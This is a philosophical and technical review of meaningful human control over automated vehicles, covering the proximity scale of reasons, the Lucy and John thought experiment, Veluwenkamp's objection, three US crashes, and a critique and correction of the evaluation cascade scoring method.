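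Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can also be reasons for action, because they structure people's more immediate intentions much as plans do. Many people can share a norm, so the relevant reasons need not all belong to the driver. Donald Davidson described how explanations of a single act can expand or contract like an accordion. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, several of the driver's reasons explain why a car steers right. She wants to leave the motorway to get home, so that she can go to bed early and do well at work the next day.

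These philosophers were explaining what a person does. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the same structure to relate people's reasons to the behaviour of a whole system, including its vehicles, drivers, roads and rules.

### The proximity scale

The proximity scale orders reasons by how closely they influence a given piece of the system's behaviour. To build it, one starts from the behaviour and works outwards. If a car steers right to leave the motorway, the driver's present intention to steer right is the closest reason. Her intention to take this exit is further away, and her plan to get home safely is further still. Beyond her own plans are the norms and values of other people, which Michon's levels do not include. Applied to this car, the scale looks like this, from the most distal reason to the most proximal:

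| Kind of reason | Example | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | travel should not cost lives | society |
| Norm | the speed limit on the exit road | policymakers |
| Design decision | the car changes lane only if there is room | designers |
| Plan | getting home safely | driver |
| Intended manoeuvre | taking this exit | driver |
| Present intention | steering right now | driver |

Designers fit between policymakers and drivers because they decide, within the law, how every car of a model will behave before anyone uses it. The scale is continuous, so its users can divide it into as many rows as they need.

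Time and complexity determine how proximal or distal a reason is. A proximal reason is close in time to the behaviour and usually too simple to break down further. A distal reason is more remote and consists of simpler ones. For example, driving home means taking certain roads, which means making certain turns at certain speeds. A distal reason influences the car only through these more proximal steps.

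The person with the distal reason does not have to decide on the steps, though. A train passenger plans to be in a certain city at a certain time without forming any intention about braking. In an automated car, the software can work out the steps, so what the car does can reflect the reasons of someone who does not operate it.

Only the order of the reasons matters, not how quickly the vehicle responds to them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that responds to a person on Earth about 14 minutes late. Her intention to steer away from a crater is still the most proximal reason, because the delay affects all her reasons equally.

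Reasons more distant in time are usually more complex, but not always. Lawmakers set a speed limit years before a trip, which makes it distal in time, yet it is simpler than most drivers' plans and applies at every moment. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not say how to combine time and complexity, so placing some reasons on the scale depends on judgement.

Adding people to the scale helps show who could be in control of the car and what that would require. A government may share control through traffic law, provided the car responds to it. The same applies to a company or to society as a whole.

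### The crash of 2016 on the scale

The Tesla in the 2016 crash was responsive to its driver's proximal reasons, because it would have slowed if he had braked and turned if he had steered. A vintage car would be just as responsive, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that this is not enough for a car that also has an automated driving mode.

The driver had at least two relevant reasons. He wanted to leave the driving to the car, judging by how long he had not touched the controls, and he wanted to arrive safely. The car responded to the first reason but failed to respond to the second in two ways. It did not recognise the lorry crossing its path. It also did not detect beforehand that the driver was in no position to take over, so it could not adopt another strategy, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane after he ignored several warnings.

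They call the result a control gap. The driver had stopped pursuing his general aim himself, and the car was not designed to pursue it reliably for him. They conclude, as the platooning paper did, that better automation can increase human control, provided it makes the car more responsive to the right reasons. The emergency stop they suggest is useful because the car only has to detect that its driver is not responding, which is much easier than recognising every lorry.

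### Lucy, John and the wrecked car

For their design example, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a highly automated car that can recognise people's reasons and follows two rules:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

Lucy is driving home in thick fog on a winter night. She distrusts technology, so she steers the car herself even though it has an autopilot. Near a dark alley, the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a smoking wreck she had not seen. Once past it, she slows down and pulls over to see what happened.

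Until the wreck, Lucy's wish to steer is compatible with her plan to get home safely, and no regulation forbids manual driving, so the first rule allows her to steer. The second rule gives her wish priority because it is the most proximal reason. At the wreck, her intention to drive straight conflicts with her plan, and the first rule excludes it. The car then follows the plan and determines how to swerve without her input. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, the same rules would have kept her from steering at all.

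John lives near Lucy and comes the same way after working late, with the autopilot driving. His car goes slowly around the wreck and begins to pull over. He knows he ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The dashboard warns him that an emergency procedure is about to begin. Then the steering wheel spins freely, the pedals stop working, and the car parks with its hazard lights on. A voice orders him to put on his safety vest and offer help while the car places an emergency call. He gets out, partly because he has no choice and partly because he is starting to realise how serious the accident is.

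The car overrides John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go home. Both conflict with the legal duty to help accident victims, which is a more distal reason than either.

The following table adds a version of Lucy's story in which she has an ordinary car.

| Case | Present intention | Plan | Legal duty to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy in an ordinary car | followed: the car goes straight on | failed: she hits the wreck | does not come into play |
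| Lucy in the imagined car | overruled: the car swerves | followed: she passes safely | she stops of her own accord |
| John in the imagined car | overruled: the pedals stop working | overruled: he does not get home | followed: the car stops |

The two interventions differ morally, although the rules treat them alike. Lucy's car overrules her to achieve something she herself wants, and she would presumably be grateful, whereas John's car forces him to help other people. Many drivers would accept the first intervention and object to the second, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating cars that make their drivers help accident victims.

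### What the order of reasons leaves open

The two rules are one of many possible policies, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that they favour safety and public regulation over individual freedom. Another policy could give certain proximal reasons priority over distal ones, and John would then have driven home. The proximity scale describes both policies equally well but gives no grounds for preferring either. Like the 2018 theory, the paper leaves that choice open to reasonable disagreement.

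The scale orders reasons by how remote and general they are, not by how important they are. If John had been taking a sick child to hospital, the legal duty to stop would still be more distal than his plan, so the car would stop unless lawmakers had written an exception for such cases.

The scale also doesn't determine which reason the car should follow when two are about equally distal. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025), a Delft philosopher who was not in the project team, raises a related problem. He argues that reasons often make neither option better and don't make the two equally good either, as when someone chooses between careers in law and music. If engineers gave every reason a numerical proximity value to settle such conflicts, they would be inventing a common unit that may not exist.

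This criticism is partly mistaken, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that proximity is not an absolute value, and their rules only require ranking reasons by proximity. But that ranking does not help if, for example, one law requires John to stop and another forbids stopping on that stretch of road. Somebody still has to decide which law takes priority.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that a car would need to understand meaning to recognise reasons and conflicts between them, which may be beyond near-future technology. They reply that tracking is a property of the whole system, and that people or clever design can handle part of it. This is convincing for reasons that engineers can build in beforehand, such as a speed limit or a barrier between cars and cyclists, but less so for their own example, in which John's car has to recognise an accident, know that the law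 requires help, and detect that he is trying to leave.

### Veluwenkamp's objection

Veluwenkamp (2022) raises the most fundamental objection in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, where he argues that the items on the proximity scale, such as intentions, plans, goals, norms and values, are not strictly reasons. He belonged to the same research group at Delft as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, and he thanks Santoni de Sio for comments on a draft.

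Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On Davidson's influential account, it is a mental state that combines a belief with a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and on the dominant view it is a fact. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no corresponding normative reason. People can also be mistaken about which facts count in favour of an action. For example, someone may know all the facts about an accident and still not see them as a reason to stop.

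This distinction is not the same as the one between proximal and distal reasons. Veluwenkamp reports that one of the authors he discusses had suggested equating proximal reasons with motivating ones and distal reasons with normative ones. He replies that both motivating and normative reasons occur at every distance. A driver may be wrong that steering right leads to the exit, or that her long-term plan will advance her career.

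Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track normative reasons, because the theory derives from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility and depends on that account for its plausibility. In his example, a drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it. She lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would count as in control. Veluwenkamp would keep the proximity scale but use it to order normative reasons from proximal to distal.

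This change creates a problem for the theory, because normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. Suppose I have a reason to drive to my mother's house because she is my mother. That reason is agent-relative, meaning it depends on who I am. If my reason is only that the visit would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness has an equally strong reason to do so. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

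The argument then runs as follows:

1. A theory of meaningful human control (MHC) should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important role in assigning that responsibility.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking them cannot play that role.
4. So the theory is incompatible with the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

For the second premise, Veluwenkamp cites the 2019 paper, which identifies the holders of reasons to determine who is or could be in control, and the platooning paper, which held drivers fully responsible to the extent that their vehicle responds to their intentions. The third premise is the crux. If an automated car has an operator and a designer who both have only agent-neutral reasons, any reason for the operator is also a reason for the designer, so the car's response to it does not single out either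 of them. This problem does not arise with motivating reasons, because they are mental states, which always belong to someone.

Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the theory three ways forward:

- They can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He considers this costly, because many moral theories, including most forms of consequentialism, hold that at least a large share of reasons are.
- They can define tracking in terms of motivating reasons. Tracking can then help to assign responsibility, but the theory loses the support of Fischer and Ravizza and needs another justification.
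- They can give up the idea that tracking helps to assign responsibility. A system would still have to track the relevant normative reasons, but tracing alone would determine who is responsible. He finds this option the most plausible.

### Replies from Delft and elsewhere

Neither Mecacci nor Santoni de Sio appears to have answered the objection in print. Santoni de Sio and colleagues published the project's synthesis in July 2022, four months before Veluwenkamp's article. They still count intentions, goals and plans as reasons, though they add that a controller's intentions matter insofar as they are relevant to a moral evaluation of what the system does. This qualification narrows which intentions count, but it does not meet the objection, because an intention can be both morally relevant and mistaken.

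Kozlovski partly defends the older, broader usage. He accepts that a car should refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. But he imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible decision, yet it seems wrong for the car to refuse. If so, a car sometimes has to follow a person's actual wishes even when there are good reasons not to. Veluwenkamp could answer that respect for an adult's choice of destination is itself a normative reason. That would explain the case, but it would bring actual wishes back into the design, because the car would have to detect them and usually obey them.

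Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a reply to the second half of the objection in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which discusses AI agents such as an automated secretary. They agree that the relevant reasons are often normative, but connect them to people's roles. For example, a supervisor has reasons to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, even if the ultimate justification for such duties would apply to anyone. They acknowledge that this limits the theory to cases in which someone with a definite role has delegated the task. A strict utilitarian would still deny that a role creates reasons of its own, so the reply is a well-motivated version of Veluwenkamp's first option.

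### How far the objection reaches into driving

The objection does not defeat Lucy's case. She intends to drive straight on because she falsely believes the lane is clear. The wreck, which she does not know about, is a normative reason to swerve, and the imagined car responds to it. Combining her wish to get home safely with the facts on the road gives the same result as Veluwenkamp's version of tracking.

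In John's case, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reach their result by adding lawmakers' reasons to the scale. John does not want to stop, but lawmakers want drivers in his position to do so. This works as long as the law is good. A society may care too little about cyclists, and a car that followed its laws and values would endanger them. On the 2019 account such a car could score well on tracking, and this is where Veluwenkamp's correction matters most. But the correction does not give engineers a way to find out what the good reasons are. In practice a public authority will usually have to decide, and its decision may also be wrong.

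Later research on driving has used both ideas of a reason. In *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla users, a car satisfies tracking if its behaviour aligns with the moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons of people such as the driver. For example, if the driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should make one that the driver considers smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measures of drivers' behaviour with their perception of control. *CARE-Drive* (2026), a framework for testing AI models that make driving decisions, describes the relevant reasons as those that justify a decision, which is closer to Veluwenkamp's view.

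The distinction matters a great deal for safety but hardly at all for the smoothness of a lane change, where the driver's preference is itself a good reason. A driver who overestimates the car's abilities may report that it does everything he wants until it fails to detect a cyclist, so driver satisfaction is weak evidence that the car tracks the reasons that count.

The argument about agent-neutral reasons is weaker when applied to driving, because traffic law already assigns different duties to different people. The duty to stop at the wreck falls on John, who is there, and not on the engineer who designed his car. A car that responds to this duty is therefore responding to a reason specific to John. The third premise is a problem only for someone who thinks such assignments have no moral force of their own.

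Veluwenkamp's preferred solution would nevertheless change one of the project's results. Calvert and colleagues partly excused the drivers who followed John past the exit for Europort, because their trucks did not track their plans. If responsibility depended on tracing alone, the drivers would lose that excuse. They probably satisfied tracing, so Mr Bos would have a better case for blaming them. They could regain the excuse only under a stricter version of tracing that also required drivers to have the abilities their role demands.

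## Scoring a dual-mode car for gaps in responsibility

If tracing alone determines who is responsible, as Veluwenkamp prefers, the method for deciding whether a particular person satisfies the tracing condition matters a great deal. The Delft team used argument in a study of three crashes, and also used a scoring table called the evaluation cascade. In both, they looked for someone who understands what the car can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

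### Three crashes

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, examined three crashes in the United States. In May 2016, a Tesla was in a fatal crash in Florida. In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In May 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries. Each car had someone at the wheel whose job was to watch the road and intervene if necessary.

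None of the three drivers had operational control just before the crash. The software was steering and setting the speed, and the drivers reacted too late or not at all. Yet someone who considers only operational control will find no gap, because at every moment the software is either driving or handing the car back to a driver who may not be ready. Calvert and colleagues therefore turned to the two conditions of meaningful human control (MHC).

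Tracking failed in all three cases because the cars did not brake or swerve as people would have wanted. In the Uber crash, the system detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that the car needed to brake, but its emergency braking was off. In their discussion, Calvert and colleagues attribute the failure to software that dismissed the pedestrian as an anomaly, but their summary of the crash gives the disabled emergency braking and an inattentive driver as the probable cause. The difference matters for tracing because somebody had to decide to switch off the emergency braking, while a wrong classification may take everyone by surprise. The system was also not designed to warn the driver that she needed to brake, so with emergency braking off, the pedestrian's safety depended entirely on her.

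The drivers and the designers both failed on tracing, but for opposite reasons. Drivers need to know how the system works and be able, in practice, to do what it requires of them. Calvert and colleagues doubted that the drivers had this ability, given the evidence that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods. But they thought drivers should at least understand that others may hold them responsible if they fail to intervene.

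The designers evidently knew what their systems could not do, since the manufacturers stated that a driver had to monitor them. But many companies had used such disclaimers to protect themselves from legal and moral consequences, so Calvert and colleagues inferred that the designers only partly recognised their own responsibility. This inference is weak, because a disclaimer states a company's legal position and is little evidence of how its engineers see their duties. Calvert and colleagues also noted that disclaimers matter most under American-style law. In Europe, the authorities that approve vehicles play an important legal role, and their officials might be among the people who could satisfy the tracing condition.

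Calvert and colleagues concluded that nobody had meaningful human control over any of the three cars, and that the same gap exists in partially automated cars generally, at SAE levels 1 to 3. Three crashes are not enough to establish the general claim. These three were also unusual, since most reported accidents with automated vehicles happened at less than 10 mph and did little damage. The official report on the third crash was still pending. The argument about design is stronger. A car that cannot handle every situation depends on a driver to step in, and if drivers cannot monitor it well enough, the gap exists on every trip, including those that end safely. Calvert and colleagues also accept that an accident does not have to mean that anyone lost control, and that a human driver might not have prevented these three.

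### How the evaluation cascade works

The crash study gives only yes-or-no verdicts, whereas the evaluation cascade grades tracing so that engineers and policymakers can see where a system falls short and by how much.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues credit the cascade to the crash study, but that article contains neither the cascade nor any scores. The source is more likely another of the project's papers, *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), which suggests an approach to putting MHC into practice and gives four examples of its application.

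The cascade covers four aspects:

- A: the exertion of operational control over the vehicle;
- B: the involvement of a human being;
- C: that person's ability to understand and use the system;
- D: that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

Only C and D correspond to the two parts of tracing. The other two are preconditions, because there is no control at all if nothing is operating the vehicle, and no human control if no human is involved.

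The analyst scores every potential agent on each aspect using a six-point scale, evidently from 0 to 5, since the results are out of 5. The highest score for each aspect counts for the whole system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues reason that one agent performing an aspect perfectly may already guarantee control. Finally, the analyst works down the list of aspects and caps each result at the one before it. The researchers call the capped results critical scores, and the last one is the system's score for tracing.

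To write this as a formula, let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the scores of the individual agents for operational control, and let *A* be the highest of them. *B*, *C* and *D* are the highest scores for the other three aspects. Then:

- critical score for the first aspect = *A*
- critical score for the second = min(*A*, *B*)
- critical score for the third = min(*A*, *B*, *C*)
- final score = min(*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*)

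The final score is therefore the lowest of the four highest scores, regardless of the order of the aspects. The order helps with diagnosis, because the analyst can see at which step the score first drops.

### The dual-mode car

The published example, a dual-mode car, has scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2 for the four aspects, so it gets 2 out of 5 for tracing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues found it fairly easy to assess whether someone or something was operating the car. The low scores were for people's understanding of how the system works in practice and of their own moral role. The calculation looks like this:

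| Aspect | Highest score | Cap | Critical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | none | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C: understanding of the system | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| D: understanding of moral responsibility | 2 or more | 2 | 2 |

The entry "2 or more" reflects an ambiguity in the published result. If the last 2 is a critical score, like the first two figures, it does not show how well anyone understood their responsibility, because the cap would have reduced even a score of 5 for that aspect to 2. A manufacturer would therefore need the uncapped scores as well as the critical ones to tell whether to work on both kinds of understanding or just the first.

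It is also unclear who earned the scores. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the method counts the highest score among all *human* agents. In the example, however, they describe the 5 and the 4 as scores for the automated driving control system, which consists of the car's control software, sensors and related hardware. They do not say which people earned the two scores of 2.

For operational control, it makes more sense to count the software. No person steers the empty car on a closed lane from the opening section, so if only humans counted, it would score 0 for operational control, and the cap would reduce every later score to 0 as well. But according to the theory, such a car can be under MHC. If the software counts, the car scores 5 for operational control, and the result depends on the operator's understanding. However, counting the software makes this aspect very easy to satisfy.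 It lowers the score only when neither person nor machine is properly driving, for example during a botched handover.

The same reading cannot explain the score of 4 for human involvement, because software is not human. That score presumably reflects how involved people are with the automated system, perhaps as its designers or as the driver monitoring it.

### An engineer and a driver who each understand half

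The cascade has a more serious flaw, which the published example does not expose. Suppose an engineer knows exactly which obstacles a car fails to detect, but considers accidents the driver's business. The driver fully accepts that she is answerable for what the car does, but believes that it detects everything. The software operates the car without difficulty and scores 5 for the first aspect. The people score as follows:

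| Aspect | Engineer | Driver | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: human involvement | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C: understanding of the system | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D: understanding of moral responsibility | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest of the person's own scores | 1 | 1 | |

The cascade uses the engineer's score of 5 for understanding the system and the driver's score of 5 for understanding responsibility, so the car gets a perfect 5. But tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, and nobody here does. When the car fails to detect an obstacle, the driver will not expect the failure, and the engineer will not have thought it his job to prevent the accident.

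The project's researchers had treated this same pattern as a failure of tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described it in their military example of the programmers and the commanders, and Calvert and colleagues found it again in the designers and drivers of the three crashed cars. If an analyst put those findings into the cascade, the gap could disappear.

The remedy is to combine each person's scores before comparing people. For every person, take the lowest of their own scores for involvement, understanding of the system and understanding of responsibility. Then take the highest of these results:

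- corrected score = min(*A*, highest value among all people of min(*b*, *c*, *d*))

Here *b*, *c* and *d* are one person's scores for the last three aspects. The engineer and the driver each have a lowest score of 1, so the car gets 1 instead of 5. Including involvement also rules out an outside expert who understands everything about the car but has no part in designing, approving or using it. Operational control stays separate because the responsible person does not have to be the one driving.

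The cascade's original rule can overstate a car's score but can never give a lower score than the corrected rule, because a person's lowest score cannot exceed the highest score anyone has for the same aspect. For the published dual-mode car, the corrected score would be at most 2, because nobody scored higher than 2 for understanding the system. It would be lower if the people who scored 2 for understanding had a poorer grasp of their responsibility.

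Under the corrected rule, sharing knowledge improves a score only when the communication succeeds. This answers a possible defence of the original rule, that people in an organisation do not all need to know everything because they can share what they know. If the engineer tells the driver about the defect, her understanding improves and her score should rise with it. His knowledge is of no use to her on the road unless he tells her.

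### Whether different raters would agree

Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective. They describe the cascade as a compressed concept that its users can expand and refine. They say it gives "some quantitative ground" to a judgement that would otherwise be purely qualitative. They do not report testing whether different raters give the same car similar scores.

The check matters because the final score can depend on a single judgement. Suppose two raters agree that a car deserves at least 4 for every aspect except understanding of the system. For that aspect, one gives the best-informed person 2 and the other gives the same person 4, so their final scores are 2 and 4. Averaging the four aspects would reduce this difference, but it would also let good scores for the easy aspects hide a failure in a necessary one. The minimum is the better choice for a theory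 that treats both kinds of understanding as necessary, but using it makes testing the individual scores more important.

Adding someone to the table can raise the highest score for an aspect but cannot lower it. A manufacturer could therefore improve its result by listing more people, especially if it is allowed to combine their best scores. Even under the corrected rule, overrating one person is enough to raise the whole system's score.

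Another assumption is that scores for different aspects are comparable. A 2 for moral understanding can limit a 4 for human involvement only if the two scales mean roughly the same thing. If a rater is strict about technical knowledge and lenient about moral awareness, the cascade will drop at the third step for every car.

The score has no pass mark either, because the theory does not specify how much control makes it fair to hold someone responsible. Santoni de Sio and colleagues take the 2 out of 5 as evidence of how much work designers still have to do. An approval authority could use such a result to compare two designs if the same raters had scored both, but it would have to decide for itself whether a 2 is high enough to allow a car on the road.

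Measuring what people understand can reduce the guesswork. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had called for social and psychological data on whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do what others expect of them. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, explored how to collect such data for a robot on a firefighting team. The robot makes ordinary decisions itself but passes morally sensitive ones to a human operator, who can also take over at any time. One such sensitive decision is whether to protect the firefighters if that means the victims cannot be saved.

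Verhagen and colleagues proposed classifying what the operator does when the robot keeps a decision for itself. Taking over a morally sensitive decision is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Taking over a decision that is not sensitive is a false alarm, and leaving it to the robot is a correct rejection. They also held a focus group with five experts, who supported quantifying the tracing condition and suggested situation awareness and performance as objective measures. Because a good outcome may be due to luck, they would interview the operator afterwards about the reasons for the outcome.

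A similar test for a dual-mode car could count how often drivers in a simulator brake when the car fails to detect an obstacle and how often they brake unnecessarily. Two raters could base the driver's score for understanding the system on the same figures. The test would not help them score an engineer or an official, whose understanding shows in decisions they make long before the trip.

Asking people directly is more useful for assessing moral responsibility. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, participants answered seven questions on scales from 1 to 10 after each trial, including whether they felt responsible and whether they had sufficient control. Their answers are good evidence of whether drivers feel responsible, but much weaker evidence of whether they understand the car.

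### From cars to autonomous systems in general

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) set out a general procedure for any autonomous system. Calvert thought interpretations of MHC were diverging, and that the existing frameworks for weapons and cars were too specific to transfer easily to other fields. He reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared MHC with related concepts, and derived principles for applying it, which he used to build a framework.

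The main change is where the analysis starts. The cascade starts with a list of agents that the analyst has to choose. Calvert's framework starts by breaking the system into components and subsystems, then relates these to the people, organisations and processes that influence them, at different distances from the technology. This gives the analyst a more systematic way to find the relevant people, including those far from the vehicle.

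In his review of weapons research, Calvert found it striking that a framework Kwik proposed in 2022 covers only the weapon's operator. An analyst who scored a system with only its operator on the list might find a gap in tracing even though a commander or designer satisfied both parts of the condition.

The proximity scale was originally a tool for tracking. Calvert presents a 2024 version that adds the automated vehicle and its surroundings and includes aspects of tracing, so an analyst can use one scale to examine both whose reasons the car follows and who understands it. But knowing how close the engineer and the driver are to the car does not determine how to combine their scores, so the analyst still has to choose between the original and the corrected rule.

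In the 2022 synthesis, Santoni de Sio and colleagues called the cascade a qualitative evaluation of tracing. Calvert goes further, calling it quantitative and saying that it provides a tangible score for the presence of MHC. The scores are still judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only tracing, one of the two conditions for MHC. A car that cannot recognise cyclists would score 5 if an engineer fully understood the defect and accepted responsibility for its effects, but it would still fail tracking on any street with cyclists.

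His review also includes an approach that could supply the missing pass mark, the "if-then" rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for autonomous weapons. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the system will carry out its task, and the "then" part states what human control is appropriate. A road authority could adapt this to the cascade by requiring, for example, a higher score for a city centre than for a closed lane. Someone would still have to justify each threshold, but the authority would no longer have to apply one standard to every road.

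Finally, Calvert gives more weight to change over time. He describes a design process, also from 2024, in which designers, regulators and society exert control from a distance by explicitly updating the system. Drivers also gain experience and training, and a car that uses AI may go on learning. He assumes that such a car will get better at following human reasons, which the white paper of 2016 had given reason to doubt. Drivers may become complacent as they gain experience. A score describes a car and the people involved at one moment. If an update changes which obstacles the car can detect, a driver who understood the old version may be wrong about the new one, and the analyst would have to score her again.

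## What automation asks of drivers and what they can do

The published dual-mode car scored only 2 out of 5 for people's understanding of the system, which raises the question of what a driver would have to know and do for it to score better. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) estimated how many different things the person in the driver's seat must be able to do at each SAE level, then considered whether drivers can meet that demand.

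### Counting a driver's tasks

The count uses a taxonomy that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. It distinguishes three types of behaviour:

- skill-based behaviour, which people carry out without conscious attention, such as keeping the car in its lane;
- rule-based behaviour, in which people consciously follow a rule they have learned, such as who has priority at a junction;
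- knowledge-based behaviour, in which people have to work out a response to an unfamiliar situation, such as a first skid on ice.

Heikoop and colleagues combined these types with the six SAE levels, which gave 18 fields. For level 0, the conventional car, they chose a European driver who has just passed the driving test, because such a driver meets the minimum requirements for being on the road.

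The researchers extracted 128 separate skills from a 2006 document on assessing test candidates by CIECA, an organisation of driving-test authorities. The skills range from checking the oil to merging into traffic. The researchers took the rules from the Vienna Convention on road traffic. They found 151 main rules that concern drivers of motor vehicles and divided these into 254 rules.

Knowledge was harder to count because nobody had listed what drivers need to know in unfamiliar situations. Heikoop and colleagues instead took 65 behaviours from the content of advanced driving courses in several European countries. Some concern the road, other traffic, the weather or the car. Many concern the drivers themselves, such as knowing their own limits, and the researchers had to add a category for these to the 1970 classification they were using.

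For levels 1 and 2, the researchers found almost no research on how automation affects a driver's whole set of skills or rules. They therefore examined eight driver-assistance systems then on the market and worked out what each one takes over. Automatic emergency braking replaces a single skill. Adaptive cruise control replaces several skills and takes over the rules on speed limits and following distance. Drivers also have to learn new skills to use these systems. They have to cooperate with them, understand which tasks the system is handling and which remain theirs, and know when it is safe to do something else. The figures for levels 3 to 5 rest mainly on SAE's definitions and on inference.

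| Behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 127–114 | 114 | 114–43 | 40–0 | 39–0 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 255–250 | 250 | 250–66 | 51–29 | 29–0 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 81–34 | 0 or more | 0 |

The range at level 1 depends on which system the car has, and the range at level 3 depends on how broad the operational design domain (ODD) is. Heikoop and colleagues marked the figure of 34 at level 3 and most of the figures for levels 4 and 5 as uncertain.

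The columns add up to 447 behaviours for a conventional car and 445 for a car at level 2, so partial automation hardly shortens the list of things a driver must be able to do. It removes 14 skills and 4 rules, mostly ones drivers already do well, and adds 16 behaviours that require thought.

The totals are rough, however, and the direction of the changes is more credible than their size. As Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge, the count gives all behaviours equal importance, so checking the oil counts for as much as an emergency stop. They also sorted the behaviours largely by source, although Rasmussen's types describe how a person performs a task, which changes with practice. A new driver probably still thinks hard about merging, which they classed as a skill. Some of the 65 knowledge-based behaviours are simple routines, such as dimming the dashboard at night or resting every two hours.

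### Why the mismatch centres on level 3

If a level 3 car has a very broad ODD, the driver's regular work shrinks to 43 skills, such as checking the tyres and lights before leaving, and 66 rules, such as those on registration and loading. Three more rules apply after an accident. But when the car requests a takeover, possibly in an emergency, the driver again needs all the abilities in the level 0 column, including the 85 of 128 skills that had gone unused until then.

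Heikoop and colleagues argued that unused skills and rules fade until they become knowledge-based. A driver who used to steer around an obstacle without thinking would then have to work out how to do it in very little time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Regular practice would keep the skills fresh but defeat much of the purpose of buying an automated car. Heikoop and colleagues concluded that using the driver as a fallback at this level seems misplaced.

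Drivers who have not been paying attention cannot immediately resume control, as the take-over times in the section on platoons illustrate. The evidence for long-term loss of skill is much weaker. In 2020, Heikoop and other members of the team wrote that no empirical research had yet investigated it for automated driving, although the literature had been warning of it for decades.

The risk of losing skills also depends on the domain. The level 3 systems of the time worked only in very restricted conditions, such as traffic jams, so their drivers would still do most of the driving and keep in practice. They might struggle to regain awareness of the traffic, but they would not have forgotten how to drive. The largest mismatch in the table therefore applies to cars with a wider domain, which did not yet exist.

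Heikoop and colleagues thought that danger remained at levels 4 and 5, even though the car no longer relies on a person. Systems can always malfunction, and by the time one does, the person may be almost incapable of driving. Even a gradual return to a lower level of automation could be hazardous.

They suggested reversing the order of automation, so that cars would first take over tasks people do badly, such as parallel parking, and leave the easier ones to drivers until later. They saw a paradox in this, because tasks that are difficult for people also tend to be difficult to program. Automated parking was an exception, since it was already among the systems on the market they had used for their count.

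Heikoop and colleagues concluded that the current levels of automation fail the tracking condition of meaningful human control (MHC), because the car's behaviour does not consistently vary with the driver's intentions, and because a level 3 car requires more of drivers than they can intend, let alone do. The number of tasks a driver has gives little support for this conclusion, since it does not determine whether the car responds to anyone's reasons. The paper's conclusion about the tracing condition is more convincing. As drivers know less about the system and can do less, designers and control-room operators become better candidates for the person who understands the system and answers for it. Heikoop and colleagues therefore called for a transition of responsibility rather than of control.

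### Eleven driving examiners

In *A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners*, Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues (2020) put these questions to eleven driving examiners whom the Dutch licensing body CBR had recruited. The examiners discussed automated driving for about two hours on 11 September 2018. The researchers based their account on minutes and the lead author's recollection, and they stress that the conclusions are their interpretation. The discussion is good evidence of what experienced examiners worry about, but it cannot show how common the problems are.

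The examiners agreed that many people do not understand the driver-assistance functions in their own cars. For example, drivers often don't know that they need not brake at the first beep of a parking sensor. The examiners did not blame the drivers, because nobody had explained the systems to them when they bought the car. They did not blame anyone else either, because they thought nobody in the chain from development to sale had the task of explaining. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues put it in the project's synthesis, no one is or feels responsible for making sure drivers understand these functions.

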